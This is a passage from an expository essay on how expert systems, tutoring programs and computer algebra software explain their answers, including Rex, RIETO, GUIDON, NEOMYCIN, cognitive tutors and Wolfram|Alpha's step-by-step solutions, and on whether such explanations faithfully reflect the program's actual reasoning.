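This approach required extra work from the developer. To produce one piece of advice about SETQ, the developer had to define variables, storage locations and replacements, and state what makes a replacement an improvement. The EES team reused many of its explanation strategies across fields, including faults in computer networks and treatment in a cardiac intensive care unit, but Paris describes the systems as "demonstration-size".

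In *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (1998), Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues reported that developers had been slow to adopt frameworks like EES. They suggested that the more abstract knowledge these frameworks required seemed onerous to people who mainly wanted the system to reason correctly. They also noted that a popular textbook on expert systems stresses the importance of explanation twice in its introduction and does not mention it again in the remaining 600 pages.

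Their own solution was to leave the expert system largely unchanged and have a second specialist design a separate representation for explanations, which the expert system would fill in as it reasoned. This spares the people who write the rules extra work, but two people then maintain two descriptions of the same field, which could become inconsistent much as code and canned text do.

Wick called XPLAIN's explanations excellent but objected that the information best suited the knowledge engineer, the person who builds the system. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) made the same complaint about existing explanation facilities in general, saying that they offered little more than a trace of detailed steps.

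That is unfair to XPLAIN's answer about potassium, which gives a physician a medical reason, but it fits the Program Enhancement Advisor better. In the sample dialogue, the answer to the second "why?" compares a transformation's "right-hand-side use" with its "left-hand-side use", wording from the knowledge base that one programmer would not normally use with another. The user then asks what a generalized variable is, and EES gives a definition. When the user replies "Huh?", EES gives an example. Wick and Thompson favoured a more radical solution that let the explanation depart from the program's own line of reasoning.

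## Explanations composed by a second problem solver

Wick and Thompson treated explaining an answer as a separate problem, which another program could solve once the expert system had finished. The resulting line of explanation is called a *reconstructed explanation*. Paris, Wick and Thompson contrasted the line of reasoning with the line of explanation in 1988. *Reconstructive Explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1989) then presented a model of how a program could construct its own line of explanation.

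MYCIN's CHRONICLER routine had already reordered the reasons for a drug choice, but it took every reason from the program's record. Wick and Thompson held that a good explanation often has to reorganize the reasoning substantially and add information, which could include arguments the expert system had never used. Fidelity was therefore no longer a condition of a good explanation. Paris seems to have been less willing to give up fidelity, and three years after the joint paper co-wrote the list of requirements that put it first.

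### How Rex composed its text

Wick and Thompson's prototype, Rex, leaves the expert system unchanged. Lacave and Díez and Barzilay and colleagues describe how it works:

1. The expert system supplies a set of clues about how it reached its conclusion.
2. A filter selects the clues that the explanation must take into account.
3. The explainer searches its own knowledge of the field for a path from the data of the case to the conclusion.
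4. Another module turns the path into English.

The explainer's knowledge is entirely separate from the expert system's. Much of it comes from textbooks, and it consists mainly of causal relationships among cues (things observed), hypotheses (possible answers) and goals (questions to settle).

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a review by Vilone and Longo (2020), reproduces one of Rex's explanations, about a concrete dam. Water seeping under the dam pushes up on its base, and drainage pipes relieve the pressure. The pressure is too high, and the goal is to find out why. The cue is that the pipes are broken, and the hypothesis is that the soil under the dam is eroding. Rex presents the broken pipes as a sign of erosion, because erosion would break the pipes, which would slow the drainage and raise the pressure.

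An engineer can follow this without knowing anything about expert systems. But the text could be the same whether the expert system had reasoned from the pipes to erosion or had eliminated every other cause. It explains what is happening under the dam, which Wick would later call a world explanation. Mueller and colleagues warn, in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), that the line between describing things in the world and explaining how a program classified them is blurry. Rex's text contains no statements about the program, and therefore no false ones, but an engineer who has just asked why the program concluded erosion could easily mistake it for an account of the program's reasoning.

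### Tight and loose coupling

According to Kühn and Birk's *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans* (1993), Rex allowed different degrees of coupling between the trace and the explanation so that it could serve different audiences. The more clues the filter passes on, the more of the original reasoning the explanation has to accommodate. If the filter passes on only the data and the conclusion, the explanation can follow any path that connects them.

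Suppose the dam program had noted muddy water in the drains, checked that the reservoir had not risen, and then considered the pipes. A tightly coupled explanation would have to include all three steps. A loosely coupled one could mention only the pipes, which might be enough for a dam owner but not for the programmer who has to maintain the reservoir check.

Vilone and Longo illustrate the difference with a program that identifies a bird in a photograph. The reconstructed explanation cites the bird's colour. A trace would also include any analysis of the background, but Vilone and Longo assume that the background did not affect the answer. If it did, omitting it would be as serious as omitting the postcode from the loan refusal. Whoever sets the filter therefore has to know which clues affected the program's answer, and a textbook on birds can't provide that information.

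### Wick's case for reconstruction

Wick set out the general argument in 1994, building on the complaint that traces suit engineers better than users. Southwick says this is partly because a trace may contain the programmer's variable names, along with rules that exist only for bookkeeping or speed.

Wick had also worked with Slagle on getting more information from traces. Their system, Joe, was modelled on the opening paragraph of a news story and answered who, what, where, when, why and how. It recorded who had entered each piece of data and when, which helps a user check the data but does not supply the missing reasons behind a rule.

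Relying on traces also restricted the builders of expert systems, who had to consider how a problem-solving method would look in an explanation whenever they chose one. Clancey's team had rewritten MYCIN's drug selection partly because nobody could explain the old version. Wick argued that reconstruction might make this less of a concern. If the expert system's strategy was too complicated for a particular user, the explainer could substitute a more understandable one.

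Wick also appealed to the way human experts explain. They cannot remember many of the details of how they solved a problem, so they combine what they remember with related knowledge, such as what they learned from textbooks. He suggested that this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good.

The comparison with human experts supports reconstruction less than it seems to. Experts reconstruct their reasoning because they don't remember all of it, whereas a program can record every step. People's accounts of their own reasoning can also be wrong, even when they read well. Listeners could follow the explanations Wick admired, but that isn't good evidence that the expert was right.

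Wick reports heated discussion at workshops in 1988 and 1990 over whether explanation was a primary task, on the same level as solving the original problem. By a third workshop, in 1993, most participants agreed that it was. This view did not require them to give up fidelity, and they noted that reconstruction raised "a number of difficult issues".

They concluded that, for some users, reconstruction could answer "what if?" and "why not?" questions without access to the expert system's method. But "what if the pipes had been intact?" can be a question about the dam or about the expert system. The explainer can work out what its textbook knowledge implies about a dam with intact pipes, but only rerunning the expert system would show what it would have concluded, and the two answers may differ.

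### What reconstruction can hide, and what it can find

Suppose the dam program contains a bad rule, which attributes high pressure to erosion whenever the dam is more than fifty years old. An engineer consults the program about an old dam with broken pipes. The program applies the rule and concludes that the soil is eroding. Rex then finds the path that includes the broken pipes and prints the explanation quoted by Vilone and Longo. The explanation is sound and the conclusion may well be right, but the engineer never sees the rule about age, which MYCIN's HOW command would have printed.

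The next dam is also old, but its pipes are intact and clogged with mineral deposits. The program again concludes erosion. This time the explainer may find no path from the data to erosion, which is a warning that something is wrong.

Wick thought that trying to justify rules an expert system had learned from experience might bring this kind of benefit, by uncovering exceptions the learning program had missed. He compared this to describing a problem at work to someone and noticing what you had overlooked. He also proposed that the expert system use the results. It could raise its confidence in a hypothesis that several methods supported, or change its strategy when the explainer found something new.

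Swartout's discovery of the myxedema error gives this idea some support, but he was trying to justify the step the program actually took. Rex has to justify only the conclusion and whatever clues pass the filter, so a bad rule can go unnoticed as long as its conclusions have other support. The rule about old dams would be noticed only at a dam where nothing else pointed to erosion.

Even then, the explainer has to report that its search failed. A designer who mainly wanted to satisfy users could have it ignore more and more clues until it found a path.

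The second body of knowledge can also become inconsistent with the first. If engineers discover that frost often breaks drainage pipes and correct only the expert system, the explainer will keep presenting broken pipes as a sign of erosion. A disagreement between the two does not by itself show which is wrong. Barzilay and colleagues also objected that the work is redundant, since finding causal chains is much like what the expert system has already done. They thought that the person responsible for explanations should not have to reproduce the field's reasoning.

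### RIETO: explaining a plan without its trace

Otto Kühn and Andreas Birk, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, took reconstruction further in RIETO, a tool that produced explanations of plans for a lathe, a machine that spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool. One printed plan turns a cylinder into a drive shaft in seven cuts. The first cut runs at 450 metres per minute, advances 0.45 millimetres per rotation (the *feed*) and goes 5 millimetres deep.

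RIETO does not need a trace. It takes the description of the job, the finished plan and a question about one value in the plan, so it can explain a plan that a person wrote as readily as one from a program. To answer "why this cutting speed?", it looks for the best rule according to four criteria:

1. The rule must be about cutting speed, whatever speed it recommends.
2. Its conditions must hold for this job, including the material and the type of cut.
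3. Its recommendation must agree with the plan.
4. Among the rules that remain, the one that fits the case most specifically is best.

The third criterion applies to everything the rule recommends. One rule for rough-cutting cast iron requires a speed below 800 and a feed below 0.8. A plan with a speed of 500 and a feed of 1 would meet the speed limit but not the feed limit. RIETO would not cite the rule to support the speed, because the citation would be misleading.

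If rules apply to the job but none supports the planned value, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the value and lists the rules that favour a different one. If no rule applies, it reports that it has no explanation. Users can also propose their own value. A user who asks why the speed is 500 and not 800 gets the arguments for each value and any that fit both. For example, a rule that limits the speed for cast iron to 600 would count for 500 and against 800. If every argument favours the user's value, RIETO reports that this value is better, whereas MYCIN's explanation facility could not have contradicted MYCIN's conclusions in this way.

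RIETO gives a more one-sided answer to a plain "why?". If at least one applicable rule agrees with the plan, RIETO cites it and leaves out the rules that disagree. The user can see those only by asking a further question. Kühn and Birk acknowledge that the third criterion introduces a bias towards the given plan, although they later recommend reconstruction because it is not biased by the system that solved the problem.

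RIETO's planner and explainer share one knowledge base, whereas Rex needs a second one for explanation. The shared knowledge base links each formal rule to the passage or expert statement it came from, and the user can ask for that source. But RIETO prints the stored wording instead of translating the formal rule, so it has the same weakness as canned text.

Kühn and Birk ask whether an explanation of this kind deceives the user. They concede the objection for developers, who need a trace to check that the system is using its knowledge correctly, but argue that what matters to the end user is whether the plan is good. They compare the best possible plan, the plan the system produced and the plan for which the explainer has the strongest arguments. They say the user should care how far each of the last two is from the best plan, and much less how far they are from each other. They also expect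 the explainer's plan to be better than the system's, because the explainer can consider everything known about a single value, while the planner probably had to ignore some relevant knowledge to find any plan at all.

That expectation is doubtful because speed, feed and depth jointly affect how fast the tool wears out and how long the job takes, so combining the best-supported value for each may not produce the best plan. Kühn and Birk illustrate RIETO with a sample session but do not compare the plans it would favour with the planner's own.

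Kühn and Birk's argument is stronger when it concerns what a single user needs for a single plan. An operator with one shaft to cut can use RIETO's arguments to judge the plan, whoever or whatever produced it. But they also wanted users to gain confidence in the system by seeing how much knowledge it contained, and the planner may not have used that knowledge. An operator deciding whether to run next month's plans unchecked needs to know how the planner arrives at them, and RIETO does not answer "how?" questions.

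## Tutoring software and the need for an expert model that can be shown

Teaching is the hardest test of an explanation because the student must learn to carry out the steps, whereas a lathe operator using RIETO only has to judge a plan. William Clancey, who rebuilt MYCIN's drug selection, ran into this difficulty when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. He distinguishes explaining how something was done from teaching how to do it in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 article. The tutor must teach "a strategy that a human can follow" because the student will have to solve similar problems alone.

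A tutoring program also has to interpret the student's work. If it solves problems in a way no person would, it may grade the final answer correctly but be unable to give useful help with a half-finished attempt.

### Experts that can only mark the answer

*SOPHIE*, by Brown and Burton, described an early tutor of this kind, which taught students to find faults in electronic circuits. The program checked a student's ideas largely by simulation. If the student proposed that a certain resistor had failed, it could calculate the voltages this fault would produce and compare them with the student's measurements.

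The calculations came from SPICE, a general-purpose circuit simulator that solved equations by starting from rough values and adjusting them repeatedly until they fitted. This was a good way to check a diagnosis, but no student would look for a broken part that way, and SOPHIE could not explain its decisions in detail. Later versions used a model of how one part of a circuit affects another. White and Frederiksen (1986), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems Based Upon Qualitative Model Evolutions*, also favoured models that describe a circuit's behaviour without exact numbers, because they can explain that behaviour as well as simulate it.

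The psychologist John Anderson classed SPICE as a *black-box* expert in a chapter for Richardson and Polson (1989), *Proceedings of the Air Force Forum for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. A black box gives the right answers, but its internal steps are either hidden or useless for teaching. A programmer could have printed all of SPICE's steps, but they would not have helped a student.

A tutoring program can do some teaching with a black-box expert model by comparing the model's answers with the student's. WEST, a tutor for an arithmetic board game, searched all possible moves for the best one. If that move bumped an opponent's piece and the student's move did not, WEST could bring up bumping.

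Anderson uses a geometry proof to show the limits of tutoring by comparing answers. A student is trying to prove that two triangles with a shared side, AB, are congruent. By comparing answers, a tutor can produce the hint "try to prove that AB is congruent to AB", which is correct but baffling. To explain the hint, the tutor needs the reasoning behind the step, which is that the shared side is one of the pairs of matching parts the proof requires.

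### Glass boxes and cognitive models

Expert systems such as MYCIN are *glass-box* experts. Their rules come from human specialists, so a student can read and learn from them. But the program may apply the rules in a way no specialist would, for instance by trying every rule that could be relevant to a goal. It can then explain what each rule contributed, but it can't give a student sensible advice on what to do next.

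A *cognitive model* also imitates the way people use their knowledge. If the imitation is good, a tutoring program can use the model to explain why a particular step comes next. Anderson expected cognitive models to support the best teaching and to require the most work. His group already spent more than half the effort of building its tutors on encoding knowledge of the subject.

His doubts about glass boxes rested mainly on one project, Clancey's GUIDON, and he regretted that few others had tried to build a tutor on an existing expert system.

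### GUIDON: teaching from MYCIN's rules

Clancey's *Use of MYCIN's Rules for Tutoring* describes GUIDON, which kept MYCIN's 450 or so rules and added about 200 tutoring rules. Before each lesson, MYCIN solved the case, and GUIDON recorded which rules had succeeded and which had failed. The student then played the consulting physician, asking for facts about the patient and proposing organisms. GUIDON compared the student's questions with MYCIN's, and the student's proposals with what MYCIN would have concluded from the same facts.

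In one printed session, the patient has meningitis and severe burns. The student asks why the burns matter, and GUIDON replies that they point to the bacterium *Pseudomonas* under MYCIN's Rule 578. The student then types HELP. One tutoring rule selects Rule 578 because the student has just asked about burns. Another detects that only one condition of Rule 578 is still open, so GUIDON suggests working out whether the infection is bacterial, fungal, viral or tuberculous.

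GUIDON also estimated what the student knew. Suppose a student proposes *Pseudomonas* for a burned patient who caught the infection in hospital and has a low white blood cell count. All three facts support *Pseudomonas*, but the last two also support *E. coli* and *Klebsiella*, which the student has not mentioned. GUIDON therefore infers that the student is probably relying on the burns.

The tutoring rules contained no medicine, and it took only about an hour to make them work with an expert system for structural engineering. MYCIN's rules were the weak part. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, describes the exchange he found pivotal. A student suggested that the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* might be causing the infection, citing the patient's age, 34. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for this, although one of MYCIN's rules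 links ages between 15 and 55 to *Neisseria*. MYCIN had not yet established the rule's other conditions, so it had drawn no conclusion, and GUIDON would have rejected any reason the student gave.

GUIDON's reply accurately reflected the state of MYCIN's reasoning but was medically wrong. The student had formed a hypothesis from partial information, as physicians do, while MYCIN worked systematically from infection to meningitis to bacterial meningitis before evaluating any organism.

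The order of MYCIN's questions was no better for teaching. In one consultation it asked in turn about brain surgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, infection in hospital, two throat and ear conditions, removal of the spleen, and burns. Alcoholism and removal of the spleen both bear on the same bacterium, but three questions about other organisms came between them. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so a student who copied its sequence of questions would have been copying the order of data entry.

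Clancey and his colleagues had thought of themselves as "applications engineers" who were simply using MYCIN's explanation facility in a new setting. They were surprised by how little it could help a student.

### What a rule leaves out

In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls an early example of this problem. In April 1975, soon after he joined the MYCIN project, he wrote an essay about why one rule was so hard to understand: if the patient is under seven, do not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline. He knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

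By 1983 he had identified three kinds of knowledge that such a rule omits:

- *Support* is the justification for the rule. Tetracycline binds to growing bones and teeth and permanently discolours the teeth, and people do not want discoloured teeth.
- *Structure* is the way the facts fit into categories. Youth belongs with pregnancy and other facts about a patient that can rule out a drug.
- *Strategy* is the plan that determines when to use the rule. A physician who meets a four-year-old does not begin by ruling out tetracycline. The rule becomes relevant later, when the physician is choosing a drug and checking for reasons against it.

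A physician who knows the support for the rule knows when to break it. If tetracycline is the only drug that could save a child's life, discoloured teeth are acceptable.

The experts had not necessarily thought through this support when they wrote the rules. When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they followed, the physicians often could not, or answered slowly and tentatively. A faithful record of an expert's thoughts might therefore have left out the justification too. Students still need a justification, partly because it helps them remember the rule, which it can do even if it is false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited this explanation. It still works as a memory aid, but it would be a poor guide to the rule's exceptions.

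Strategy was harder to spot, because the authors had built it into the order of a rule's conditions. Rule 535, slightly simplified, has five:

1. The infection is meningitis.
2. Only circumstantial evidence is available.
3. The meningitis is bacterial.
4. The patient is over 17.
5. The patient is an alcoholic.

If all five hold, there is some evidence for *Diplococcus* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2).

The order of the conditions makes no logical difference, but MYCIN checked them from the top, so putting age before alcoholism stopped it from asking whether a child was an alcoholic. Alcoholism, unlike being over 17, is a reason to suspect *Diplococcus*, because it can let organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and weakens the body's defences.

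The first and third conditions contain part of a larger plan to establish that the patient has meningitis, then identify its type, then look for the organism. MYCIN followed this plan, but its WHY command could only print the conditions and could not explain why meningitis came first.

### NEOMYCIN: changing the process

Clancey could have kept MYCIN and attached a textbook account of diagnosis to it, much as Rex added textbook knowledge to an existing expert system. But if a student had then followed the textbook and formed an early hypothesis, GUIDON, which still used MYCIN as its standard, would have rejected it.

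When users have to imitate a process, the designer should change the process instead of disguising it. Clancey and his colleagues reorganised MYCIN's knowledge into a new program, NEOMYCIN, which made diagnoses in a way that a student could copy.

They took the strategy from Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford for good teaching, whose interviews and classes they recorded. Beckett could describe how to think about a case without naming any disease. For example, he advised students to ask general questions before narrowing their focus, and not to leave out "the important things on top", meaning the broad categories of disease.

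NEOMYCIN expresses this kind of advice in 75 *metarules*, which contain no medical terms, and stores the medical facts separately. One metarule directs the program to pursue any unusual causes of a hypothesis, and an earlier one covers common causes. If the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the unusual causes and finds a group of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. A low white blood cell count would be relevant to these bacteria, but the program first asks the broader question of whether anything has weakened the patient's defences.

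The metarules control every question NEOMYCIN asks, so the program can cite them as its actual reasons. In Clancey's example, it asks whether the patient has had seizures. To explain the question, it reads its list of current tasks, skips those that only apply a rule, and reports those that changed the focus, such as the decision to test for meningitis. The explanation is selective, but it mentions only tasks the program was carrying out.

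The same tasks help interpret a student's questions. When a student asks about seizures, a related program called ODYSSEUS lists the hypotheses the student might be testing, including meningitis and bleeding around the brain. It then uses the student's other questions to narrow the list.

For the redesign, the team needed many hours with the people who wrote MYCIN's rules to work out what each condition was for. There was also little evidence that students could use the new strategy. Beckett's best student reasoned the way Beckett taught, so at least one person could learn it, but Clancey accepted that it might not suit everyone. In 1986 the tutors that would teach from NEOMYCIN were still under development.

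Clancey later concluded that no program is a glass box in itself, because its transparency depends on how the design fits the practices of the people who use it. Looking back in 1993, he thought he should have begun by giving students MYCIN itself and challenging them to find cases where it failed and explain why. MYCIN's original trace would have been the right explanation for that exercise, even though it was a poor model of diagnosis, because the students would have been studying the program rather than imitating it.

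### Cognitive tutors

Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University designed its tutors around a cognitive model from the start. In the method Anderson, Corbett and colleagues describe, developers choose the screen on which students will work, plan the curriculum with an expert, design a model that solves the problems on that screen, and build the teaching around the model's rules. Aleven (2010) adds in *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that such models both run the tutor and help developers understand how students think.

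Each rule includes the goal it serves, which makes the rule easier to turn into a hint. For example, one geometry rule applies when the goal is to prove two triangles congruent and the triangles meet at a point where two lines cross. The hint can name that goal, point out the opposite angles at the crossing, and suggest proving them equal. A student can use this hint without seeing the rest of the proof.

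To follow the student's work, the tutor searches for a sequence of rules, correct or faulty, that would produce what the student has typed so far. Anderson calls this *model tracing*, and illustrates its difficulty with an exercise in the programming language LISP, in which the student has to test whether *a* is less than 2 percent of *c*. LISP puts the operator first, so one correct answer is (> (/ c 50.0) a), which tests whether *c* divided by 50 is greater than *a*. Another student is about to type (> (/ a c) .02), which tests whether *a* is *more* than 2 percent of *c*. Both answers begin with (> (/, so the tutor cannot identify the mistake until the student types the *a*.

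A cognitive tutor's hints must match the rules in its program, and those rules must match the way students think. A programmer can check the first requirement, but the second depends on a claim about people that may be false. Brown and VanLehn's work on subtraction suggests testing that claim by deleting a rule from the model. If the rule corresponds to a piece of a student's knowledge, the model should then make mistakes that real students make. If it makes mistakes that no student makes, its rules divide up the skill in the wrong way.

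In *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2014), Pane, Griffin and colleagues tested one of these tutors in about 150 American schools. They paired similar schools and randomly chose one in each pair to adopt the tutor's algebra course for two years, while the other kept its usual course. The tutor's course had no detectable effect in the first year. In the second, it raised high-school scores enough to move a typical student up about eight percentile points. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant. Because the course combined software with ordinary classroom teaching, it is unclear from the trial how much of the gain came from hints that matched students' thinking.

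Tutors that use large language models can produce steps without a rule-based model of the student. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared two such tutors in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey (*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, 2025). Both used OpenAI's GPT-4, and one worked like an ordinary chatbot. The other had instructions to give hints without revealing the answer, and its designers supplied it with the correct solution to each problem and teachers' advice about common mistakes.

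Practice scores were 48 percent higher with the ordinary chatbot than with no AI, and 127 percent higher with the tutoring version. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI help, while students who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as the group without AI help.

The tutoring version did not have to work out the solution, so its hints could lead students through a teacher's method whether or not GPT-4 would have used it. This may not matter for learning the method, but a student who took the hints as an account of how GPT-4 solves problems could be misled on the next problem, for which no teacher had supplied the answer.

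## Step-by-step solutions in computer algebra

Long before GPT-4, some software showed students one method of solving a problem while using another. Computer algebra systems, which manipulate formulas exactly instead of approximating them with decimals, often use methods no student could follow. The clearest example of this mismatch is Wolfram|Alpha, a website that answers mathematical and factual questions and has offered a "Show steps" button since 2009.

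*A New Level of Step-by-Step Solutions in Wolfram|Alpha* (Wolfram, 2017) discusses producing the steps by tracing the algorithm that computed the answer. This would work for most first derivatives, because Wolfram|Alpha finds them much as a person does, by applying identities from a large table. But it computes most integrals by methods that "a human wouldn't possibly execute by hand", usually the Risch algorithm or a technique based on Meijer G-functions. The steps it displays for these integrals come instead from heuristics a person would use, such as looking for a substitution or integrating by parts.

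Integrating a function means finding an antiderivative, a function whose derivative is the original one. The Risch algorithm turns this search into an algebra problem. It can also prove that a function has no antiderivative among the *elementary* functions, which are built from powers, roots, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions. For integrals from zero to infinity, a program can use Meijer G-functions, a very general family that includes many familiar functions. If the program can rewrite the function as a product of two of them, a known formula gives the integral.

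Few students would want to see the trace. Lichtblau's *Symbolic definite integration* describes the integration code in versions 5 and 6 of Mathematica. For indefinite integrals, the code combined a partial version of the Risch algorithm with extensive lookup tables. These tables could rewrite part of a problem and restart the whole process. Several people had written the code over about 15 years, and Lichtblau wrote that no one person understood all of it.

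Sam Blake began writing the step-by-step integrator in 2004, before joining the company. In Wolfram's *New Methods for Computing Algebraic Integrals* (2021), Blake reported that it was still in use and that its roughly 350 rules could solve more than 99 percent of the integrals in calculus textbooks. The company now describes the steps less carefully. In the 2017 article, it promised to show "how one could find the answer", which is accurate. On the current product page, Wolfram|Alpha's *Step-by-Step Solutions*, it promises to "explain how that answer was found". This is false for most integrals unless the company has replaced its main integration methods since 2017.

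### One integral, worked twice

To integrate x·e^x, the Risch algorithm relies on a nineteenth-century principle of Liouville's that restricts the form an elementary antiderivative can have. For this function, the antiderivative must have the form q·e^x, where q is an unknown polynomial in x.

1. Differentiate q·e^x, which gives (q′ + q)·e^x.
2. This has to equal x·e^x, so q′ + q = x.
3. Differentiating a polynomial lowers its degree, so q must have the same degree as x. Write it as ax + b.
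4. Then q′ + q = ax + (a + b), which equals x only if a = 1 and b = −1.
5. The antiderivative is (x − 1)·e^x.

A student would integrate by parts, using the rule ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du.

1. Let u = x and dv = e^x dx, so that du = dx and v = e^x.
2. The integral becomes x·e^x − ∫e^x dx.
3. The remaining integral is e^x, so the answer is x·e^x − e^x, or (x − 1)·e^x.

Anyone who doubts the answer can check it by differentiating. The product rule gives e^x + (x − 1)·e^x, which equals x·e^x, the original integrand. This check is the same whichever method produced the answer.

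The second solution is a purer reconstructed explanation than Rex's, because it needs no clues from the program that found the answer. It shares only the problem and the result with the first solution.

The Risch method can also settle questions that the student's methods cannot. For e^x/x, the equation becomes q′ + q = 1/x, and q may now be a ratio of polynomials. If q stays finite at x = 0, so does the left side, but 1/x does not. If q grows like 1/x^k near zero, then q′ grows like 1/x^(k+1), which is at least as fast as 1/x², and no other term grows fast enough to cancel it. No such q exists, so e^x/x has no elementary antiderivative. A student trying substitutions will keep failing without knowing whether a cleverer one would work.

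### Answers without steps

Sometimes Wolfram|Alpha's main engine solves a problem that its step generator cannot, and the user gets the answer without steps. Readers described several cases in comments on Wolfram|Alpha's article *Step-by-Step Math* (2009). In October 2010, one reader asked for the limit of (sin x / x)^(1/x²) as x approaches 0 and got the correct answer with a message that the steps were unavailable.

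In January 2011, another reader could not get steps for the integral of 3^x/(4 − 9^x). The reader had solved it by hand and got a different answer, but accepted that the site's was right and wanted to find their own mistake. The substitution u = 3^x turns the problem into a standard textbook integral, so a teacher could have supplied the steps. The staff replied that the site did not yet show steps for every function.

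The Risch algorithm's actual steps would not have helped this reader find an error in a substitution. Inventing plausible lines that ended in the right answer would have been worse. By leaving the steps out, Wolfram|Alpha's designers made the same choice as RIETO's, whose program reported when it had no explanation.

The separation also became visible in November 2010, when several users complained that they could no longer see steps for derivatives, although the answers were still correct.

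### Integrators that work by hand methods

Early integration programs did not need a second process. James Slagle, who later worked with Wick on Joe, wrote SAINT at MIT in 1961. He rated it "approximately at the level of a good college freshman" and noted that it used many of a freshman's methods, including heuristics. A trace of SAINT would have looked something like a student's work, including false starts. In 1967 Joel Moses, also at MIT, completed SIN, which searched less and tried to recognise at once which method suited a problem. Risch published his algorithm two years later.

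A large enough set of rules can still compete with such algorithms. Blake mentions Rubi, an integrator by Albert Rich with more than 6,700 rules. Its steps would be easier to read than the Risch algorithm's, but it has too many rules for a student to learn.

SymPy, a free computer algebra library, has a module called *manualintegrate* that imitates hand methods and can return its steps. SymPy's ordinary integration command tries this module along with several other algorithms, so the steps describe the real computation only for some integrals. SciML's *SymbolicIntegration.jl*, a package for the Julia programming language, has a Risch method and a rule-based method, and lets the user choose in advance which one to use.

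### Mathpert: solving the problem as a student would

Michael Beeson, a mathematician at San Jose State University, wanted software to show the steps it had actually used to solve a problem. In the late 1980s he began publishing on Mathpert, a program for learning algebra, trigonometry and calculus that he later renamed MathXpert. One of the eight design criteria he eventually listed for such software was *cognitive fidelity*, meaning that the program, like Anderson's cognitive models, should solve a problem as a student would.

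In *MathXpert*, Beeson put the "glass box" or "transparency" principle first and stated it as "show all the steps". The correctness principle is that "you can never derive an incorrect answer". The user remains in control, so the program gives help only on request. The size of the steps should suit the student's level.

To solve 3x + 2 = 11, the student selects the 2 and chooses "subtract from both sides" from a menu of legal operations, and the program carries it out. A beginner sees 11 − 2 on the right, while a student practising the topic sees 9. A student who gets stuck can ask for a hint, the next step or the whole solution, which the program builds from the same kinds of operation.

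About 1,600 operations have a label, from "unknown" to "well-known", that controls how much detail appears. Beeson planned to adjust the labels to each student, but when he tried this, the solutions became awkward, with one or two big steps among many tiny ones. So the labels now describe an ideal student who is ready for the chosen topic.

The program hides some of its work. In one integration problem, it splits a fraction into simpler ones (partial fractions) in a single step, because the algebra would distract a student who is learning to integrate. Beeson calls this a black-box operation inside a glass-box solution.

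Another hidden part keeps the visible steps valid. Suppose a student starts from b = 0 and divides both sides by b. The left side, b/b, simplifies to 1 and the right side, 0/b, simplifies to 0, so the student has derived 1 = 0. Each step follows a familiar rule, but dividing by b requires that b is not zero. Beeson reports that most other systems allowed this derivation. MathXpert has a "prover" that tracks such conditions and blocks the division. If the student solves ax = 1 for x, the program allows the division but records the assumption that a is not zero. The program shows these assumptions only if the student asks for them.

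Beeson describes a controlled experiment at a high school in Estonia, where two of four calculus classes could use MathXpert after school. The lowest final exam score was 79 percent in the classes with access and 12 percent in the others. Beeson gives no averages and does not explain how the school chose the classes. The program also prevented errors and gave hints, so it is impossible to tell from this result how much the visible steps contributed.

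Cognitive fidelity limits how powerful a program can be. The limit was acceptable for MathXpert because its exercises end with first-year calculus, but Wolfram|Alpha also answers questions that no student could work out by hand.

### When checkable steps can replace faithful ones

Wolfram|Alpha's steps for an integral are less faithful than MathXpert's to how the program found the answer, but a student loses little because the steps amount to a proof. If every line follows from the one before, the answer (x − 1)·e^x is right however the computer found it and whatever the steps leave out. Rex's explanation of the dam lacked this strength because it could leave out evidence against erosion.

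Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding it. MathWorld gives the example of ((2x + 1)e^x + 1) / (2√(x + e^−x)), which six computer algebra systems failed to integrate in tests by Desmond in 2026. A student can confirm in a few lines, by differentiating, that its antiderivative is e^x·√(x + e^−x). A program might find this antiderivative by differentiating millions of candidates until one matched. The student could check the answer without seeing the program's trace, which would be a long list of wrong guesses.

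Steps that a reader can check independently can substitute for a faithful account of how the software found the answer, provided that they establish the claim in question. In a comment on *Step-by-step Solutions for Definite Integrals in Wolfram|Alpha* (Hurst, 2014), a reader asked why the integral of cos(e^t) contained the obscure function Ci. The staff replied that cos(e^t) has no elementary antiderivative and that a substitution would show this. The substitution is correct, but it shows only that the antiderivative is Ci(e^t). Proving that no elementary antiderivative exists requires an argument like the one for e^x/x. A reader cannot check that kind of claim by differentiating, because there is no formula to differentiate.

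The steps must also include the conditions under which they are valid. Beeson's example is the integral of 1/x from −1 to 1. The usual antiderivative, ln|x|, is 0 at both ends, so many systems gave 0, although the integral is undefined because 1/x is unbounded near x = 0.

A less obvious case is the integral of 1/(2 + cos x) from 0 to 2π. A common method gives the antiderivative (2/√3)·arctan(tan(x/2)/√3), which passes the differentiation check wherever it is defined. Its value is 0 at both endpoints, so subtracting them gives 0, but the integrand is positive everywhere and the integral is actually 2π/√3, or about 3.63. The calculation is wrong because it ignores the antiderivative's jump at x = π. Errors like this can result from the subtle issues that Raab (2013) notes in translating the Risch algorithm's algebraic result back into a statement about functions.

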